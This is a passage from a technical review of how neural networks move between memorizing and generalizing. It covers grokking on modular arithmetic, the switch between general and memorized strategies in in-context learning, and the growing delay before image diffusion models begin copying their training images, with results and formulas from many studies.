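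Later measurements support a close link between shrinking weights and the length of the delay. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time to generalize sevenfold, but the weight norm at generalization stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. Weaker weight decay raised this norm to 63, and larger primes also raised it. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) used the rate at which weights shrink to predict delays. After calibration on one setting, its formula predicted the delays in 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%, though the delays varied by a factor of 41. But reaching the right norm was necessary and not sufficient for generalization, so the norm is more useful for predicting when a network generalizes than for fully explaining why.

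Numerical precision matters most when there is no weight decay. Computers often store numbers with 32 bits, and at that precision adding anything smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. If there are only two possible answers and the right one's logit is higher by more than about 17, its computed probability rounds to 1, and the part of the gradient that would raise that logit becomes zero. A network that keeps enlarging the logits of memorized answers could therefore stop improving before it has learned the rule. Weight decay would prevent this by keeping the logits small. Rounding does not always stop training, however. Power and colleagues' network generalized without weight decay.

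### Whether weight decay is needed

In theory, doubling the weight decay should roughly halve the delay. The usual software multiplies the decay strength λ by the learning rate η, so each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) for linear models and found the same scaling in modular addition.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) varied λ over a wide range for arithmetic modulo 97, with ten runs for each value. The table shows some of the results.

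| Weight decay λ | Runs that generalized | Average steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | |

Raising the penalty strength λ from 0.1 to 1 made generalization six times faster. Outside a middle range of λ, most or all runs failed to generalize within the time allowed. At λ = 5, the penalty was probably too strong for the network to hold any good solution.

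The minimum weight decay needed for grokking depends on the rest of the training procedure. In Song and Ye's experiments with division modulo 113, all networks with at least about 60,000 parameters generalized within 5,000 epochs, even at a weight decay of λ = 0.01. Raising λ a hundredfold made generalization only about ten times faster. For two of six primes, they also found a network size at which every run grokked without weight decay. Their networks did use another form of regularization, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

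Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that grokking can occur without regularization, using a model simple enough to analyse exactly. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, is the label times a small number ε, so its sign always matches the label. The other inputs are random noise. One experiment used 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and ε = 0.01.

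With so many noise inputs, the model soon finds a combination that happens to match most training labels. It learns the core feature much more slowly. Its prediction multiplies that feature by two weights, u and v, and each weight's gradient is proportional to ε and to the other weight. If ε, u and v are all small, their product takes a long time to grow. Test accuracy stays low, then rises to 100% even without weight decay.

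In this model, weight decay lengthens the delay, the opposite of its usual effect in modular arithmetic, because it holds back u and v. At λ = 0.001, test accuracy never reaches the target of 95%. Gning and Dohmatob conclude that weight decay affects the delay and the achievable accuracy but does not determine whether grokking occurs. Their proof shows that grokking needs no weight decay, but its strength still matters, because too much prevents generalization both in their model and in modular arithmetic. Their model also starts with the useful feature among its inputs, whereas a network learning modular addition has to construct the circle.

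These explanations are compatible. Slow feature learning, large starting weights and a weak signal can each delay when a network learns the rule, while weight decay can remove memorized answers once the rule is available. They do not explain why some networks show no delay at all.

### Which solution a network learns first

Song and Ye studied this question by varying the number of parameters. They trained two-layer transformers on half of all division problems modulo each of ten primes between 97 and 139, with λ = 1 and a limit of 5,000 epochs. For each prime and network size, they measured the generalization time, which is the number of epochs until test accuracy on division reaches 99%. In a separate experiment, they measured the memorization time, which is the number of epochs until a network of the same size reaches 99% training accuracy on random data with the same information content.

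The training answers for division modulo 113 contain 43,300 bits, so storing them at 0.785 bits per parameter takes about 55,000 parameters. Networks somewhat larger than this still learned the rule first, without a delay, so grokking does not begin as soon as a network is large enough to store the answers.

Memorization time depended mainly on how full the network would be. If f is the number of bits to memorize divided by the capacity of the network, the measured times roughly follow

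T = 12.068 exp(11.109 f).

For 110,000 parameters, f is 43,300 / (0.785 × 110,000), or about 0.50. The formula gives 12.068 × e^5.57, which is about 3,180 epochs. For 552,000 parameters, f is about 0.10, and the formula gives 12.068 × e^1.11, or about 37 epochs.

Larger networks also learned the rule faster, but the difference was much smaller. For a network with P parameters and a prime p, Song and Ye fitted a generalization time of about 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^−0.452 × P^−1.11 epochs. The table compares the two formulas for p = 113.

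| Parameters | Share of capacity needed | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 0.50 | 3,180 | 240 |
| 552,000 | 0.10 | 37 | 40 |

With five times as many parameters, memorization becomes about 87 times faster and generalization about 6 times faster. The smaller network learns the rule long before it could have memorized the answers, so there is no delay. In the larger network, memorizing the answers takes about as long as learning the rule. The 40-epoch figure is an extrapolation, because the generalization formula for this prime is based on networks with at most about 250,000 parameters.

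The memorization times for small networks are probably too low, because Song and Ye left out the slowest runs, those that had not finished after 5,000 epochs. They later ran two networks of about 113,500 parameters for longer, and these needed 10,416 and 11,724 epochs, while the formula gives about 2,700. But they also scored the training examples with dropout switched on, and memorization appeared 2 to 14 times faster with it switched off.

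If grokking begins when memorization becomes faster than generalization, the network size at which the two measured times are equal should predict the size at which grokking begins. Song and Ye defined the latter as the smallest size at which all ten runs, each with different random starting weights, showed a delay. Across the ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988. The predictions were consistently too high, by about 48%, but they added information beyond the capacity estimate.

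The crossing is a less independent forecast than this correlation suggests, because Song and Ye took the generalization time and the delay from the same division runs. It also worked less well when they changed the training procedure. When they tested seven strengths of weight decay, they could determine both the crossing and the beginning of grokking in only 19 of 42 cases. There the crossing predicted no better than the prime and the weight decay alone. The results support the idea that the order of learning depends on two speeds, but the exact size must be remeasured for each setting.

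The same formulas predict that grokking disappears when the prime p is large. The number of training problems grows roughly with the square of p, so memorization takes longer, while the fitted generalization time falls slightly. As p grows, memorization therefore comes first only in larger and larger networks. Above a p of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), the two fitted curves no longer cross, so no network of any size should grok consistently.

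Song and Ye tested the prediction on larger primes and found five cases of consistent grokking beyond 168, at the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. In their main test at 197, however, 31 of 177 runs still showed delays of one to six epochs. When they measured both times directly at six primes from 173 to 197, the curves crossed, contrary to the formulas. The prediction was right about the trend, but 168 is only a rough estimate of where grokking disappears.

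Reducing the training data at p = 197 brought grokking back. When the training set was cut from 50% of the problems to 40%, grokking began in networks with about 760,000 parameters, and at 25% it began in networks with about 107,000. A smaller training set is quicker to memorize, so a smaller network can memorize it before learning the rule.

Song and Ye's two learning times concern which solution appears first. They complement the efficiency results of Varma and colleagues, which are about the solution that remains after long training. A network that has ample capacity to memorize, and does so quickly, can still end up with the rule if it has enough data and trains for long enough.

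### How the budgets interact

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) jointly varied the share of problems used for training, the width of the network, the learning rate and the weight decay. The tasks were addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The networks were simpler than transformers, with two hidden layers and about 100,000 to 960,000 parameters. Of 384 planned runs, 28 became unstable and 356 finished. Test accuracy reached 95% within 150,000 steps in 297 of the finished runs.

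Among those 297 runs, the number of steps to generalize was roughly proportional to

H^−0.27 D^−2.04 η^−0.50 λ^−0.64,

where H is the width, D the share of problems used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the training data made generalization about four times faster. Doubling the weight decay made it about 1.6 times faster, doubling the learning rate 1.4 times and doubling the width only 1.2 times.

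A wider network can generalize in fewer steps yet use more compute. In these networks, the compute per step grows with the square of the width, so doubling the width quadruples it. The number of steps falls by a factor of only 1.2, so the wider network needs about 3.3 times as much training compute to generalize. In Song and Ye's small transformers, however, generalization time fell slightly faster than the number of parameters grew, so larger networks learned the rule with about the same total compute. Whether a larger network needs more compute to learn the rule therefore seems to depend on its design and on the range of sizes.

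The formula explains 73% of the variation, and adding interactions between the settings raises this to 82%. Extra weight decay makes less difference when there is more data, so the two can partly replace each other. Kataria also writes that wide networks gain more from a higher learning rate and are less sensitive to weight decay. But the signs of the fitted coefficients imply the reverse, because the formula predicts time, so a positive coefficient means a smaller speed-up.

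Kataria proposes that networks are structurally prevented from generalizing when weight decay (λ) is below a sharp boundary near 1, but the evidence for this is weak. Nearly all runs at or above λ = 1 generalized, but so did more than half of the runs at some lower settings, and Power and colleagues' network generalized with no weight decay after almost a million steps. The boundary more likely separates runs that can generalize within 150,000 steps from those that need longer.

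In all these modular arithmetic experiments, more data made generalization faster. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) found a task where this holds only up to a point. They trained transformers to compare two five-letter strings, such as short pieces of DNA, by filling in a 6 × 6 table of scores. Each interior entry follows from three of its neighbours by a fixed rule, which adds 5 points for a matching pair of letters and subtracts points for mismatches and gaps. They varied the number of distinct examples and kept the model and training procedure the same.

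Networks generalized in the fewest updates when the dataset was of intermediate size. With more examples, they took longer to reach the same accuracy on both training and test data. On three-digit multiplication, more data helped at first and then made little difference, so the slowdown depends on the task.

So and colleagues also gave each table four random bits that the network could only memorize. With large datasets, networks fitted the 36 scores before the four random bits. Just above the dataset size at which generalization became possible, adding examples made the networks fit the training tables sooner. A partly learned rule accounts for many of the answers, which leaves less to memorize.

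To explain why large datasets slow learning, So and colleagues studied a simpler task in which a row of black and white cells changes by a fixed rule. For one such rule, no single cell helps to predict the result on average, but in a small sample some cells do by chance. These chance patterns give the network something to learn first, but they fade as the dataset grows. When the researchers added such patterns to the training data, networks generalized faster on an unchanged test.

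## In-context learning: general methods that give way to memorized tasks

In-context learning is a trained transformer's ability to work out a new task from examples in its input, called the context, without any change to its weights. In experiments on this ability, networks often first learn a method that works for every task of a certain kind. With more training, they can replace this method with knowledge of the particular tasks in their training data. In modular arithmetic, by contrast, networks often memorize the training answers first and learn the rule later.

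### Two ways to predict the next ball

The simplest task in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses urns that each hold balls of C colours in fixed proportions. The researchers create D training urns and choose each urn's proportions at random, with every possible mixture equally likely. For each training sequence, a program picks one of the D urns and draws balls from it, returning each ball before the next draw. The transformer predicts the next colour from the colours drawn so far, without being told which urn they came from.

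The program draws new sequences at every step, so storing old ones would help little. The network can instead memorize the D urns, which helps with new sequences from those urns but not with new urns. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) therefore find the word "memorizing" misleading and call such a network specialised.

The memorizing predictor is the best possible one for the training urns. Its prior, meaning its assumption before the first draw, is that the balls come from one of the D urns, each equally likely. After each draw it updates the probability of every urn, and it predicts colour k with probability

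Σ P(urn d | draws) × (share of colour k in urn d),

summed over the D urns. The generalizing predictor has a prior that covers every possible mixture. If colour k has come up n times in t draws, its probability for k is

(n + 1) / (t + C).

This rule works for any urn and contains no information about the training urns. The two predictors can disagree strongly. Suppose every ball is red or blue and there are only two training urns, A with 90% red balls and B with 20%. The table shows each predictor's probability that the next ball is red.

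| Source of the balls | Drawn so far | True share of red | Memorizing | Generalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn A | 3 red | 90% | 89% | 80% |
| A new urn | 5 red, 5 blue | 50% | 24% | 50% |
| A new urn | 50 red, 50 blue | 50% | 20% | 50% |

After three draws from urn A, the memorizing predictor is almost exactly right. When the balls come from the new urn, its predictions get worse with more draws, because the probability it assigns to urn B approaches 1. Urn B fits those draws better than urn A, the only other urn it has memorized.

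The memorizing predictor also has an advantage on training urns when there are many of them. Cagnetta and Christensen show that the number of draws it needs to identify the right urn grows only with the logarithm of D. The generalizing predictor has to estimate every colour's share from scratch, and its excess loss shrinks slowly, as about (C − 1)/(2t).

### More tasks and more training

Wurgaft and colleagues credit Kirsch and others with first demonstrating a threshold in the number of tasks, in image classification. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) made the idea widely known. Each of its tasks was a linear regression problem with eight hidden coefficients. The context contained up to 16 inputs with noisy answers, and the network had to predict the next answer. The memorizing predictor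 averages the coefficients of the training tasks, giving more weight to tasks that fit the context. The generalizing predictor applies ridge regression to the examples in the context.

The experiment varied the number of tasks while keeping the network and the total of 128 million training sequences fixed. With up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, even though the memorizing predictor would have given a lower training loss.

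They then kept the number of tasks fixed and doubled or quadrupled the number of sequences. The extra sequences moved the network away from ridge regression only up to a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), above which they brought it closer. Seeing more of each task therefore doesn't by itself explain why the network moves away from ridge regression. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced accuracy. Making a small transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold, while making a larger one wider had no effect on it.

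Wurgaft and colleagues looked for the same pattern in urn, linear regression and classification tasks. In the classification task, the context lists items with one of two labels, then shows a noisy version of one of these items without its label. The memorizing predictor ignores the context and compares the noisy item with every item in the training set. The generalizing predictor finds the most similar items in the context and uses their labels.

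For each kind of task, they trained small transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks (item-label pairs for classification), usually for 100,000 steps. They kept the network and training settings the same within each comparison. They scored each network's predictions from 0 (identical to the generalizing predictor's) to 1 (identical to the memorizing predictor's).

After a fixed number of steps, networks trained on more tasks were closer to the generalizing predictor. With an intermediate number of tasks, networks approached the generalizing predictor early in training and then moved to the memorizing one, so their performance on new tasks improved and then declined. This pattern is called transient generalization, a name Wurgaft and colleagues trace to Singh and others (2023). They trace the observation itself to Chan and others (2022).

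The two teams disagree about what happens when a network trains on many tasks. Raventós and colleagues concluded that a network trained on more tasks than the threshold keeps approaching ridge regression however long it trains. When they extended the training of small transformers to 2 million steps, the threshold did not move. Wurgaft and colleagues found that, with 256 or 512 regression tasks, their networks approached both predictors at once but approached the memorizing one faster. They expect such networks to switch to the memorizing predictor eventually, but this is an extrapolation, since a network can approach one predictor faster without ever moving away from the other.

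Results on another task support an upper limit. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the current one. With more than about 256 chains, the network memorized only some of them. Extrapolating the trend suggests it would memorize none with more than about 5,000.

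### A formula for the switch

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch by treating the two predictors as rival hypotheses about the training data. They model a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictions. The weight on the memorizing predictor is the probability that a learner with a preference for simple hypotheses would give it after N training steps on D tasks. The logarithm of the posterior odds, memorizing against generalizing, is

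η(N, D) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ln 2 × [K_M(D)^β − K_G^β],

and the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−η)). The two predictors have equal weight when η is zero.

The first part is the loss term, in which ΔL(D) is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss on training sequences is than the generalizing predictor's. Each step adds evidence for the memorizing predictor, but later steps add less because neural networks use data less efficiently than an ideal learner would.

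The subtracted part is the complexity term. K_M and K_G estimate the number of bits needed to describe the memorizing and generalizing predictors. For each predictor, the researchers compressed a short program, together with any data it needs, using four standard tools and took the smallest result. K_M grows with D because the memorizing program needs a table of all D tasks, which the generalizing program doesn't. Early in training, the complexity term favours the generalizing predictor, but the loss term grows with N and eventually outweighs the complexity term.

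This is close to comparing description lengths, which count every bit saved on the data the same as a bit added to the model. Here, though, three fitted parameters set the relative weight of the two. The parameter α describes how quickly the value of further training diminishes, β how strongly the network is biased against complexity, and γ the overall weight of the evidence.

For each network design and type of task, the researchers fitted these three numbers to 80% of the combinations of N and D and held out the rest. They describe the formula's predictions as almost perfect on both sets. Over 72 such grids, the formula explained on average 97% of the variation in the networks' regression predictions. It matched 92% of their classifications, and its rank correlation with their urn predictions was 0.97.

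The held-out conditions came from the same grids, so this test shows that the formula can interpolate within them, but it is weaker evidence about much larger networks or longer training. The formula also does not apply at the very start of training, where it would imply that an untrained network generalizes perfectly. In three of the classification grids, the researchers had to multiply the estimated size of the generalizing program by five to get a good fit.

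Setting η to zero gives the number of steps at which the network switches:

N* = [ΔK / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)),

where ΔK stands for the whole complexity term. This number grows faster than D for several reasons. A larger table of tasks increases ΔK. It also reduces ΔL, because many random urns come close to covering all possible mixtures, so knowing the exact urns is less of an advantage. The exponent is greater than 1, which magnifies both effects. For illustration, suppose that α is 0.5 and that four times as many urns double ΔK and halve ΔL. The ratio then becomes four times as large, and the switch takes 16 times as many steps.

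The researchers extended training to 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512 so that they could observe the switch. The time to the switch did grow faster than linearly. In the last two cases they observed, progress towards memorization was even slower than the formula predicts. If ΔL becomes small enough, the predicted time exceeds any practical training run, which would look like a threshold in the number of tasks.

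Raventós and colleagues measured a time that grew much more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. But they recorded when a network was closest to ridge regression, the point at which it starts to move away, rather than when it was halfway to the memorizing predictor.

Wider networks memorized more, and the formula captures this with a smaller fitted β. Complexity thus seems to carry a smaller penalty in larger networks, although β is only a fitted number and does not explain why.

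### A race between two circuits

*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) attributes the threshold to how fast different parts of a network learn. In the paper's classification task, the context contains 100 labelled items followed by an exact copy of one of them without its label. A one-layer transformer memorized the labels when the training set had far fewer than 10,000 distinct item-label pairs, and learned to copy the label from the context when there were far more.

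To test whether limited capacity for storing labels set the threshold near 10,000, they built a simplified model that adds the outputs of two separate circuits. One is a small network that memorizes labels. The other is an attention mechanism, which compares the final item with those in the context and copies the label of the match. The memorizing circuit could learn up to 50,000 labels, the largest number they tried, so capacity did not set the threshold.

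The circuits affect each other only through the remaining error. Early in training, the copying circuit learns at a speed proportional to c/L, where L is the number of items in the context and c is the average probability that the memorizing circuit still gives to the wrong label. c starts at about one half and falls towards zero as the network memorizes labels, so the copying circuit almost stops learning. If memorization finishes first, the network never learns to copy.

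The time to learn copying is proportional to the context length, L. In separate experiments, the time to memorize grew as about the 0.7th power of the number of pairs. The two times should therefore be equal at a threshold number of pairs proportional to L^(1/0.7), or L^1.43. In the full transformer, the measured exponent was 1.41, so doubling the context length raises the threshold about 2.7 times. Song and Ye similarly compare learning times in modular division, but there the faster solution only comes first, whereas here it can prevent the slower one from forming.

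This account makes predictions about individual runs that the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues does not. The time to learn copying depends exponentially on the starting weights, so near the threshold, runs with identical training settings should have opposite results. In about 250 runs with different random starts, networks did tend to learn copying either fairly early or not at all. The formula makes the same prediction for all these runs because it contains only N and D. Nguyen and Reddy also predicted that copying would be harder to learn if every context had exactly 50 items with each label, since a slight imbalance normally pushes the copying circuit in the right direction. Many more networks did fail to learn it in that case. Neither predictor's complexity obviously changes, so a comparison of loss and complexity gives little reason to expect more failures.

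For three kinds of task, the formula predicts how far a network has moved between the two predictors at any point in training. The circuit model applies to one of these kinds and has not been extended to the urn task, where the network does not need to find a matching item.

The accounts also differ on what makes the general method disappear. In the circuit model, once the network can copy, very little error remains and memorization becomes extremely slow. The copying circuit then keeps strengthening, and the general ability lasts, unless training penalizes the circuit's weights. With that penalty, the circuit shrinks once the memorized labels are good enough to replace it. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no term for such a penalty because it relies on a difference in training loss.

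Differences between the tasks probably explain this disagreement. When the context contains an exact copy of the item, copying can reduce the loss almost to zero, so memorization has almost no advantage unless the copying circuit carries a penalty. In the urn task, knowing the training urns lowers the loss even without such a penalty.

### Recent theories

Cagnetta and Christensen analysed the urn task without fitting any parameters. Instead of drawing new sequences throughout training, they used a fixed set of N sequences, each with T draws, and varied its size. D urns with C colours have D(C − 1) independent proportions. The best possible learner that estimates these proportions from the training data has an average excess loss of about

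D(C − 1) / (2NT).

The network should therefore learn the individual urns once the total number of draws, NT, is well above DC, which is 16,384 for 512 urns and 32 colours. The amount of data needed to learn the general method depends on the number of colours but not on the number of urns, so with many urns the network learns the general method first. Transformers followed both predictions closely after the researchers tuned the models' size and training settings for each dataset.

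In this theory, the data needed to learn the urns grows only linearly with D, while Wurgaft and colleagues found that training time grows faster than linearly. These results are compatible because a network may take many more steps to find a solution than the data requirement alone would suggest. Cagnetta and Christensen leave open how learning proceeds during training.

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) question whether the two predictors are separate solutions. They studied the regression task with kernel regression, a simpler method whose features stay fixed during training. As the amount of data grows, the method first learns the average of the training tasks, then an approximation to ridge regression, and finally more complicated terms that depend on details of the particular tasks. The general method is thus roughly an unfinished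 version of the memorizing one, and it can later disappear without two competing circuits.

This theory predicts that the number of tasks matters less than their statistical distribution. Turnbull and Simon tested this by training 12-layer transformers on several sets of 256 regression tasks. The sets had the same average and the same spread in every direction, but differed in their fourth cumulant, which measures one way a distribution departs from a bell curve. Reducing this cumulant to 30% of its usual value delayed memorization, and setting it to zero kept the network generalizing for the whole training run. A threshold that depends only on the number of tasks cannot explain these results, and the formula based on loss and compressed size would at least need a different measure of complexity.

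Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, derived the exact course of training for a still simpler network, a single layer of linear attention. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed quantities computed from the context, so training it amounts to linear regression. If the data are split into suitable independent directions, the weight zᵢ in each direction follows

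zᵢ(t) = zᵢ(∞) + [zᵢ(0) − zᵢ(∞)] e^(−Λᵢt),

where Λᵢ is the variation of the training data in that direction plus the strength of weight decay. The network learns quickly in directions where the data vary a lot and slowly in the others.

With ten input dimensions, this network has 110 trainable weights. When it trained on 10 contexts, its training loss fell almost to zero while its test loss rose. With 100 contexts, its test loss fell steadily. In a version with 100 weights and no weight decay, the gap between test and training loss peaked at 100 contexts, as in double descent.

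The solution is exact but covers only part of the problem. Each context has its own task, so the model cannot separate the effect of adding tasks from the effect of adding examples. Turnbull and Simon also point out that linear attention cannot represent the memorizing predictor. It can overfit a small set of contexts, but it cannot generalize first and later switch to memorized tasks.

### Why longer training has opposite effects

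Training lowers an objective, the training loss plus any penalty on the weights. A network may first learn a solution it can find quickly, but with enough training it tends to move to one with a lower objective.

In grokking, the general rule has the lower training objective when there are enough training examples. Memorized answers can also fit the training data, but the rule needs smaller weights, so weight decay favours it and longer training helps the network generalize. In the urn task, the memorizing predictor has the lower objective because it predicts the training urns better. After three red balls from urn A in the example above, its expected loss on the next ball is 0.325, compared with 0.362 for the generalizing predictor. Longer training therefore moves the network away from the method that works on new urns. Some image generators also generalize first and copy their training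 images only late in training.

The difference depends on the training data as well as the kind of task. In experiments by Varma and colleagues, networks that had learned the rule for modular addition lost it when training continued on too few sums, because memorizing those sums took smaller weights than applying the rule. Conversely, a network trained on enough urns may gain so little from memorizing each one that it keeps the general method for as long as anyone is likely to train it.

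## Image diffusion models: the time before copying begins

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Like the networks with transient generalization, it can first learn to produce new images and then, with more training, begin to reproduce its training images. Researchers have measured how many training steps each stage takes while keeping the network and dataset fixed.

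### How a diffusion model learns to remove noise

During training, a program adds noise to an image x to produce

y = e^(−t) x + √Δ ξ, with Δ = 1 − e^(−2t),

where ξ contains one random number per pixel, drawn from a normal distribution. At t = 0 the image is clean, and at large t almost nothing of it remains. The network receives y and t and predicts ξ. The loss is the average squared error of this prediction.

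The score is the gradient of log p(y), which points in the direction in which the probability density of noisy images rises fastest. It equals the best prediction of the noise ξ divided by −√Δ, so a network that predicts the noise well has also learned the score. To generate an image, a program starts with pure noise and follows the score in many small steps until t reaches zero.

The best prediction depends on which clean images could lie behind y. A finite training set contains only n images, and the lowest possible training loss belongs to a predictor that treats these as the only images in existence. Its estimate of the clean image is an average of the training images, in which image xᵢ has a weight proportional to

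exp(−‖y − e^(−t) xᵢ‖² / (2Δ)).

The memorizing predictor in the urn task works the same way, with urns in place of images. Suppose the squared distance in this formula is larger by 2 for the second-closest training image than for the closest. The closest image then has 2.7 times the weight of the second at Δ = 1, and 22,000 times the weight at Δ = 0.1. As the noise disappears, the closest image gets almost all the weight, and the result is a copy of it.

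A regression model can fit its training data exactly and still predict well. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model cannot do both, because a model that fully minimizes its training loss produces copies of its training images. It generates new images only if something prevents it from reaching that minimum.

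### Measuring the two times

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets, a common design for image networks, on 32-by-32-pixel greyscale photographs of faces. They varied the training set from 128 to 32,768 photographs and the networks from 1 to 16 million parameters. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images and counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second-nearest. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images.

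With 4 million parameters, the network needed about 100,000 steps to produce good samples, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training image. The table shows the calculated time between the two.

| Training images | Good samples after | Copying begins after | Steps in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 100,000 steps | 100,000 steps | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 steps | 300,000 steps | 200,000 |
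| 32,768 | 100,000 steps | 9.8 million steps | 9.7 million |

In a run with 1,024 photographs, the network produced no copies after 190,000 steps, but 47.2% of its images were copies after 1.62 million.

Doubling the network's width halved the number of training steps needed to reach each stage, so the dataset size at which the window closes stayed about the same for the three widths tested. Doubling the width also quadrupled the number of parameters. If compute per step grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the wider network uses about twice as much training compute to reach either stage.

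Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same linear delay in networks with about half a billion parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. A formula fitted to runs with at most 2,048 images predicted to within 12% when memorization would begin with 16,384 images. They also found the delay when fine-tuning the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion and when training diffusion models on text.

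### Whether repetition explains the delay

The more images a dataset has, the less often training uses each one. Bonnaire and colleagues normally used 512 images per step, and copying began after 300 steps per training image, so training had used each image about 154,000 times by then. This number is the same for all datasets with at least 512 images, so copying might simply require a fixed number of repetitions.

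To test this, they trained networks with full batches, so that every step used each image once, whatever the dataset size. Copying still began later for larger datasets, in proportion to their size, so less frequent repetition could not have caused the delay. The test on faces covered only 128 to 512 images, but an experiment with up to 4,096 points from two overlapping clusters gave the same result.

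Results for ordinary batches conflict. In small networks trained on 128 points, Favero and colleagues found that batch size did not change the number of steps before memorization. Marion and Wu varied the batch size from 16 to 128 on CIFAR-10 and found that doubling it halved the number of steps, so memorization began after about the same number of repetitions per image. Their use of Adam alone doesn't explain the difference, because the cluster experiment also showed a linear delay with full batches and Adam. Repetition may still affect the timing in ordinary training, even though the delay can occur without it.

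### Smooth parts first, sharp parts later

The score that minimizes the training loss has a smooth part and a sharp part. The smooth part is close to the score for faces in general and depends little on which photographs are in the training set. The sharp part matters when little noise is left. Around each training image, it points steeply towards that image. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones, which is called spectral bias. They can therefore learn to generate new faces long before they learn to copy the ones in the training set.

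Favero and colleagues explain why the second stage takes longer with more data. Each of the n training images accounts for only 1/n of the data, so the sharp region around it has little influence on the loss, and the network learns that region about n times more slowly. All images contribute to the smooth part, so the time to learn it does not depend on n.

Bonnaire and colleagues derived both times for a random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights. This layer computes p features from inputs with d dimensions, and training changes only the second layer. As in Bai and Huang's linear attention, training splits into independent directions. The eigenvalue λ of a direction measures how strongly the features vary along it in the noisy training data. The time to learn a direction is proportional to

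p / (dΔλ).

When p is much larger than n, and n much larger than d, the eigenvalues that affect the loss form two groups:

- About d eigenvalues are large and proportional to p/d. Inserting this into the formula gives a learning time proportional to 1/Δ, which does not depend on n.
- About n eigenvalues are small and proportional to p/n. Their learning time is proportional to n/(dΔ), so doubling the dataset doubles it.

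Learning the first group lowers both training and test loss. Learning the second lowers the training loss further but raises the test loss.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, found the same two groups in a U-Net trained on 256 faces, with a gap near the 256th eigenvalue. They then added a penalty on large weights, just strong enough to hold back the second group. With the penalty, the network's test loss was no worse and it produced no copies in 10,000 steps, compared with about half of its images otherwise. This is stronger evidence than the matching times alone, because suppressing the proposed cause prevented the copying.

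They also replaced the network with a simpler method that let them choose how many directions to include. With 3,072 faces, a small number of directions gave blurry images. An intermediate number gave new faces that differed from the corresponding training images in features such as gender and hairstyle. With all 24,576 directions, the method reproduced the training images.

### Too little time or too small a network

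A network may fail to copy its training images because training stops early or because it lacks the capacity to represent the sharp parts of the score. Bonnaire and colleagues call these dynamical and architectural regularization, respectively. In the random-features model, architectural regularization begins when the number of training examples exceeds the number of features.

If a network is large enough to memorize its training images but has not had time to, longer training on the same images will eventually produce copies. Longer training won't make a network that is too small produce copies, though switching to a larger network might. Bonnaire and colleagues needed larger datasets to avoid copies when they trained networks for three or eight times as long as it took to produce good samples.

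Marion and Wu confirmed the linear delay with 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. They consider the question of why diffusion models do not memorize in large-scale use largely settled, because with enough data, copying would take longer than any reasonable training run. Their explanation is convincing for a model's output as a whole but does not rule out copies of individual images. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) note in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* that the image generator Imagen sometimes reproduced training images almost exactly, although its developers reported no overfitting.

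Whether diffusion models copy rare images first may depend on how researchers define rarity. Merger and Goldt (2026) found in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* that models copied images most when the training set contained few similar ones. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) rated faces in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* by how common their labelled attributes were, using attributes such as baldness or lipstick, and found that models copied faces with common attributes earlier in training. A face can have common attributes and still be far from all others in pixel values, so the two results need not conflict.

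### What the network learns before it copies

Marion and Wu now see the main open question as what a diffusion model learns before it starts copying. In their experiments, which used networks of 3 to 201 million parameters, larger networks began to memorize sooner but produced better images before that point. The ratio of network size to dataset size alone does not explain this, because adding data also improved the images but delayed memorization. In some runs, image quality worsened for a time during training, as the statistical distance between generated and real images fell, rose, and fell again. Marion and Wu could not explain this double descent.

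Favero and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces, with no images shared between them, and had both generate images from the same random noise. Before the networks began copying their training images, they produced nearly identical faces, so by then they must have learned mostly about faces in general.

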